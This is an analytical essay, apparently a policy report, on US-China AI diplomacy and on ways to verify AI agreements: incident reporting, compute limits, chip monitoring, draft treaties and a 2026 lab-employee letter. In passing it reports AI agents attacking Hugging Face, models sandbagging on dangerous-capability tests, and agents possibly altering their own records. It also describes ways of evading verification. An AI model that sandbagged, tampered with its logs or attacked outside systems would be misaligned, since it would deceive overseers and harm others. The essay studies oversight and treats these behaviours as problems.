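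It is hard to say how much any of this influenced governments. Track 2 experts had discussed human control of nuclear weapons before Lima, but the American government had separately been urging China to promise it. The experts' clearest contribution is that some people in each country now know whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. They could help most by drafting the parts of the incident channel that the governments have not specified, such as the threshold and the form for a first warning. Tsinghua and Brookings could test a draft in a joint exercise without waiting for leaders to approve it at a summit.

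### A limit or a foundation

Many people who follow the talks think these have gone about as far as the relationship allows. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively, and advised against "excessive illusions". Bessent also said in New York that nobody should have illusions. Politics in Washington may soon make the talks harder, as William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls from January. A dispute over Taiwan could also end the talks suddenly, as has happened before. Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump before the September summit not to bargain over arms sales to the island, which Beijing wants him to reconsider.

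The record since 2023 gives this view some support. Woodside led to one meeting, and the dialogue that China announced in May 2026 had to start over. Each government has also promised only what it was already willing to do. Nothing agreed so far limits which models a company may build or release, and Trump has ruled out slowing down.

The more hopeful view is that governments develop a habit of talking before they agree on rules. Analysts quoted by CBS News thought the September summit mattered because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The talks have made some progress since May, when Washington would not confirm that a dialogue existed. By September the two governments had published nearly identical descriptions of it, and the November chip rule did not end it. The American and Soviet navies also began with modest promises, and they kept meeting yearly even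 when relations were much worse than those between the United States and China now.

The pessimists are probably right that the two governments won't agree to limits on building AI, at least while Trump is president. There is less reason for pessimism about incident reporting, because the main gaps are administrative and neither government would have to give up chips or models to fill them. If the talks are laying the groundwork for a reporting system, officials should by now be appointing duty officers, agreeing on a reporting threshold and holding a first test call. There is no public sign of this yet. A one-page agreement with two telephone numbers and a deadline for answering would be more progress than another warm statement about human control from a fourth summit in Miami.

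## Whether restraint could be verified

Verification, or checking that each party keeps an agreement, is hard for AI largely because of what else an inspector might see. Making sure that the other country has not trained a forbidden AI model would probably require a close inspection inside the buildings where its companies keep their best models. An agreement to maintain a telephone line is easier to verify, because two duty officers can test the line every week without revealing any secrets.

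### When inspectors see too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, a common explanation for the rarity of arms control, cannot be the whole explanation, because a country can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But an inspection thorough enough to rule out hidden weapons may also reveal how to attack the inspected base.

In one model of arms control, a country might arm in secret while its rival watches. A deal needs enough openness that the risk of being caught deters cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the rival can be trusted with, no deal is possible, even though both countries would save money by making one.

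The minimum depends heavily on the temptation to cheat. To simplify, suppose a cheat gains g if nobody notices and loses l if the other side finds out. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection, q, is high enough:

q ≥ g / (g + l)

If a country would gain as much from cheating as it would lose from being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is a tenth of the loss, 9% is enough, but if the gain is ten times the loss, the chance must be at least 91%. Hiding a minor accident is probably near the low end of this range, and running a secret project that might produce superintelligence near the high end.

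Some arms control agreements survive because countries can check compliance without letting inspectors in. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count. They never agreed to limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite.

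Other deals survive because inspectors see very little. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors could visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The INF Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

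Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States reportedly did get its own spies into the inspection effort. Other governments could not be sure that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the war of 2003.

Opening a frontier data centre to inspectors is risky because it may hold a company's best model, its customers' files and perhaps some military work. Inspections can also expose weakness. British officials resisted them in the 1930s partly to hide how low their stocks of war material had fallen. Chinese officials may feel the same about their chips, especially the smuggled ones. Trump, by contrast, refuses to open up American AI because he believes the United States is far ahead.

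### Reports of accidents

Checking a promise to report accidents exposes very little, because the country that suffers the accident can compare the warning with its own network records, and no inspector has to enter a data centre. A government could cheat by keeping quiet, and might go undetected for a long time. Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days, and only because OpenAI told it. But silence usually gains a government little beyond avoiding embarrassment, so even a modest chance of exposure may keep it honest. Each government could also test the other occasionally by asking about an intrusion whose source it already knows.

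A deliberate attack passed off as an accident would be harder to expose, because the main evidence is the agent's records, which the company or the agent may have altered. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that could help, the cryptographic commitment, which is a short string computed from a file. The string does not reveal what the file contains, but changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If companies sent their governments commitments to their agents' records every hour, they could later prove that they had not rewritten the records after an accident. The method cannot expose records that were false from the start.

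### Tests before release

Once a model is public, anyone can check a developer's claims about it. CAISI already tests Chinese models without help from Beijing. If a Chinese company claimed that its new model refused to help design a pathogen, and this was flagrantly false, American testers could probably find out within days.

A developer could cheat by testing one version of a model and releasing another, or by training the model to pass test questions the developer knows in advance. The model may also perform below its ability on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Verification is weakest for models that a company uses but never releases. Most of the OpenAI agents that caused trouble in 2026 ran on such models. An outsider might not learn that a company had skipped the tests on such a model until something went wrong.

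Testers also have secrets to protect, because a good test of knowledge about biological weapons contains some of that knowledge. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could inspect the test program and then run it on the others' private data, seeing only the result. Such demonstrations rely on confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner.

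Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China, because its designers did not mean it to resist great powers. It is therefore better suited to company audits than to verification between two rival governments.

### The size of a large training run

A limit on training would need much more intrusive checks, but it has one advantage. Large training runs need a great many chips, and chips take up space and use electricity. The number of chips is

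chips = operations / (speed of each chip × time)

Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the country needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts in total, roughly as much as 37,000 average American homes. The assumed speed and power are about right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

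Such a site is expensive and conspicuous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost around $1 billion. The builders would also need a substation, cooling plant, network cables and hundreds of workers. Satellites could photograph the construction and measure some of the heat. Construction usually takes longer than 90 days, so a rival would have a fair chance of noticing a new site before training began.

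A country could start a prohibited training run in a data centre it already uses for lawful work, and nothing would look different from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives inspectors two separate jobs. They have to check what the known data centres are doing and make sure that nobody has hidden others.

Finding a secret training run late is still better than missing it. If the United States leads by seven months and discovers a Chinese run after three, it has lost less than half its lead, and its companies can resume training at once. China can tolerate less delay in detection, because an American run hidden for three months widens a gap that already worries Beijing.

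### How a compute limit wears out

Small changes to the example make the site much easier to hide:

| Training run | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 90 days | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| One site, a full year | 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 16 sites, 90 days | 10²⁶ | 2,000 at each | 2.8 MW at each |
| One site, 90 days, after two years of efficiency gains | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
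| One site, 90 days, after four years of efficiency gains | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.6 MW |

Splitting a training run across sites normally slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. As a precaution, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of speed.

The last two rows of the table assume that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three every year, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2. A limit of 10²⁶ operations that seems strict when the two presidents sign it could be very loose by the end of the next American presidential term.

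Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like answering users' questions and can run on scattered machines. A rule that counts only pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, would miss all the computing used for reinforcement learning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) still uses pre-training operations as a rough proxy for danger, because experts cannot yet agree on how to show that a model is safe.

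A developer can also use distillation to copy some of a stronger model's abilities, while its own training may stay well below a compute limit. The limit would therefore need a second rule on who may query the strongest models and how many times.

### Draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues have since drafted a much more detailed agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

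The draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out another training run of that size, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other powers might join later.

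Efficiency gains help explain why the 16-chip rule is so strict. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of efficiency gains, they could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

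The draft agreement's limits on research are the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can test a new training method on a few chips, without an electrical substation. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and hope this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

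A treaty like this would also require China to declare all its AI chips, including those smuggled in violation of American law. China would be unlikely to do so if the United States could use the list to prosecute the suppliers. Some kind of amnesty would probably have to come first, and Congress would strongly object to it.

### Ways to check what chips are doing

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper by Scher and Thiergart, governments would want to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the possible methods by how much help they need from the country being monitored. Satellites and spies need little or no help, inspectors need its permission, and some methods depend on rules about the hardware. The table below draws mainly on Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues.

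| Method | What it could check | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where chips are and who owns them | Misses smuggled and undeclared chips | Could start now with new chips; older ones are hard to find |
| On-site inspection | Hardware, wiring and seals | May expose company or military secrets | Possible now if governments allow it |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Nobody has fully solved the analysis | Small pilots |
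| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Operators may disguise one job as another | Research stage |
| Secure chip features | Which programs and models ran on a chip | Buyers may not trust a foreign chip maker | Basic versions on sale; new ones would take years |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Depends on loyalty, fear and skill at lying | Could start fairly soon |
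| Intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Findings are hard to share or prove | In use now |

A network tap, a small device on the cables between the chips, could make cryptographic commitments to all the data that passes. Inspectors would later pick a few moments at random, and the operator would have to supply the data for those moments to a neutral data centre that both countries guard. Machines there would check the data against the commitments, repeat that piece of the work and report whether it was what the operator had declared. The inspectors would never see the data. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the conflict between transparency and security, and the guarded machines would fill that role here.

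Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction f of it breaks the rules, the chance of catching at least one violation in n random checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is forbidden, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding some of it. If the share is 10%, 29 checks give the same chance. These figures hold only if the operator cannot predict which moments the inspectors will choose and the taps cover every cable. Repeating the same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different answers, so inspectors would need a way to tell harmless rounding differences from fraud.

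Building the checks into the chips would be neater but would require more trust. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a hidden backdoor, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would be even more suspicious of a chip that openly sent data to inspectors, and Washington would not trust data from a Huawei chip. Verification devices outside the chip can use older, simpler technology that engineers from both countries can examine or build together.

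The oldest way to verify restraint is to rely on insiders to expose violations. If 500 employees know about a secret project and each independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. But employees do not act independently, and fear can silence all of them at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its secrets for years despite its huge staff.

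Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats could probably evade the technical methods until engineers make much more progress. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules for data centres today but could after five years of serious work. The two reports agree on most points, but their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because Miles Brundage worked on both. Their estimates are also judgements about devices that mostly do not exist yet.

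Some companies have started building verification systems. The British hardware firm amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system to recompute work, with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips, so the secret run in the example would fill around a thousand racks. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its successes as well as its failures. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which would profit from a market for verification. Lucid's arrangement is still the right kind of test, because the people trying to break the system control the test plan.

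Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 meeting in Venice where Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, stressed the need for AI verification. Chinese engineers would eventually have to help design the verification devices, because Beijing is unlikely to install American equipment in its data centres based on an American test report.

### People in military decisions

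A promise to keep people involved in military decisions, such as the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, would be very hard to check. An inspector could read the manuals and watch an exercise in which an officer has to approve each strike, but the software may behave differently in a war, and no army will let its main rival read its targeting code. A drone that waits for approval and one that does not may differ by a single setting, which a technician can change in minutes.

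A violation might be discovered only after a battle, if at all, perhaps because someone captured the weapon or noticed that it had reacted faster than a person could. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable now, and expect only a limited improvement after five years of work.

Cryptographic commitments to military records could help a little after a disputed incident. If an army had stored one for every decision to fire, it could later reveal the relevant record and show how long an officer took to approve the machine's recommendation. But nobody could force an army to reveal an embarrassing record, and a system could enter approvals that no person had given.

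A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control may need less verification than the other promises. Each government has strong reasons of its own not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the gain from cheating in the earlier formula is small. That gain would grow if one side came to fear an attack too fast for its leaders to respond to. The promise would then need a kind of verification that nobody knows how to provide.

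### The letter asking for tools

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a rival company.

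According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, particularly for automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not ask anyone to stop or pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly supports the request and also reads it as preparation for a slowdown that governments might want later.

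This modesty probably helped the letter collect so many signatures, since people can want a way to slow or stop AI development without agreeing on when to use it. It also fits the technical evidence. If the devices need about five years of serious work, governments that wait for a frightening accident before starting will have little to install when it happens.

Automated research may be harder to monitor than a large training run. AI agents that write code and plan experiments mostly run on a finished model, so a device that detects only training would miss much of their work. One of the claims that Amodo says a company might have to prove is that its internal research agents use a particular model version that has passed agreed tests. Requiring this would be useful even without a speed limit, because it would cover unreleased models, which ordinary release tests miss.

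American companies could try these tools on one another first, since they face the two governments' problem on a smaller scale. No company wants to slow down alone or show its competitors how it trains its models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said after the Hugging Face attack, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". A system that let OpenAI and Anthropic check each other without revealing trade secrets would still have to withstand Chinese and American spies before governments could rely on it. But it would give engineers years of practice on real data centres, and they could start without waiting for Beijing to agree.
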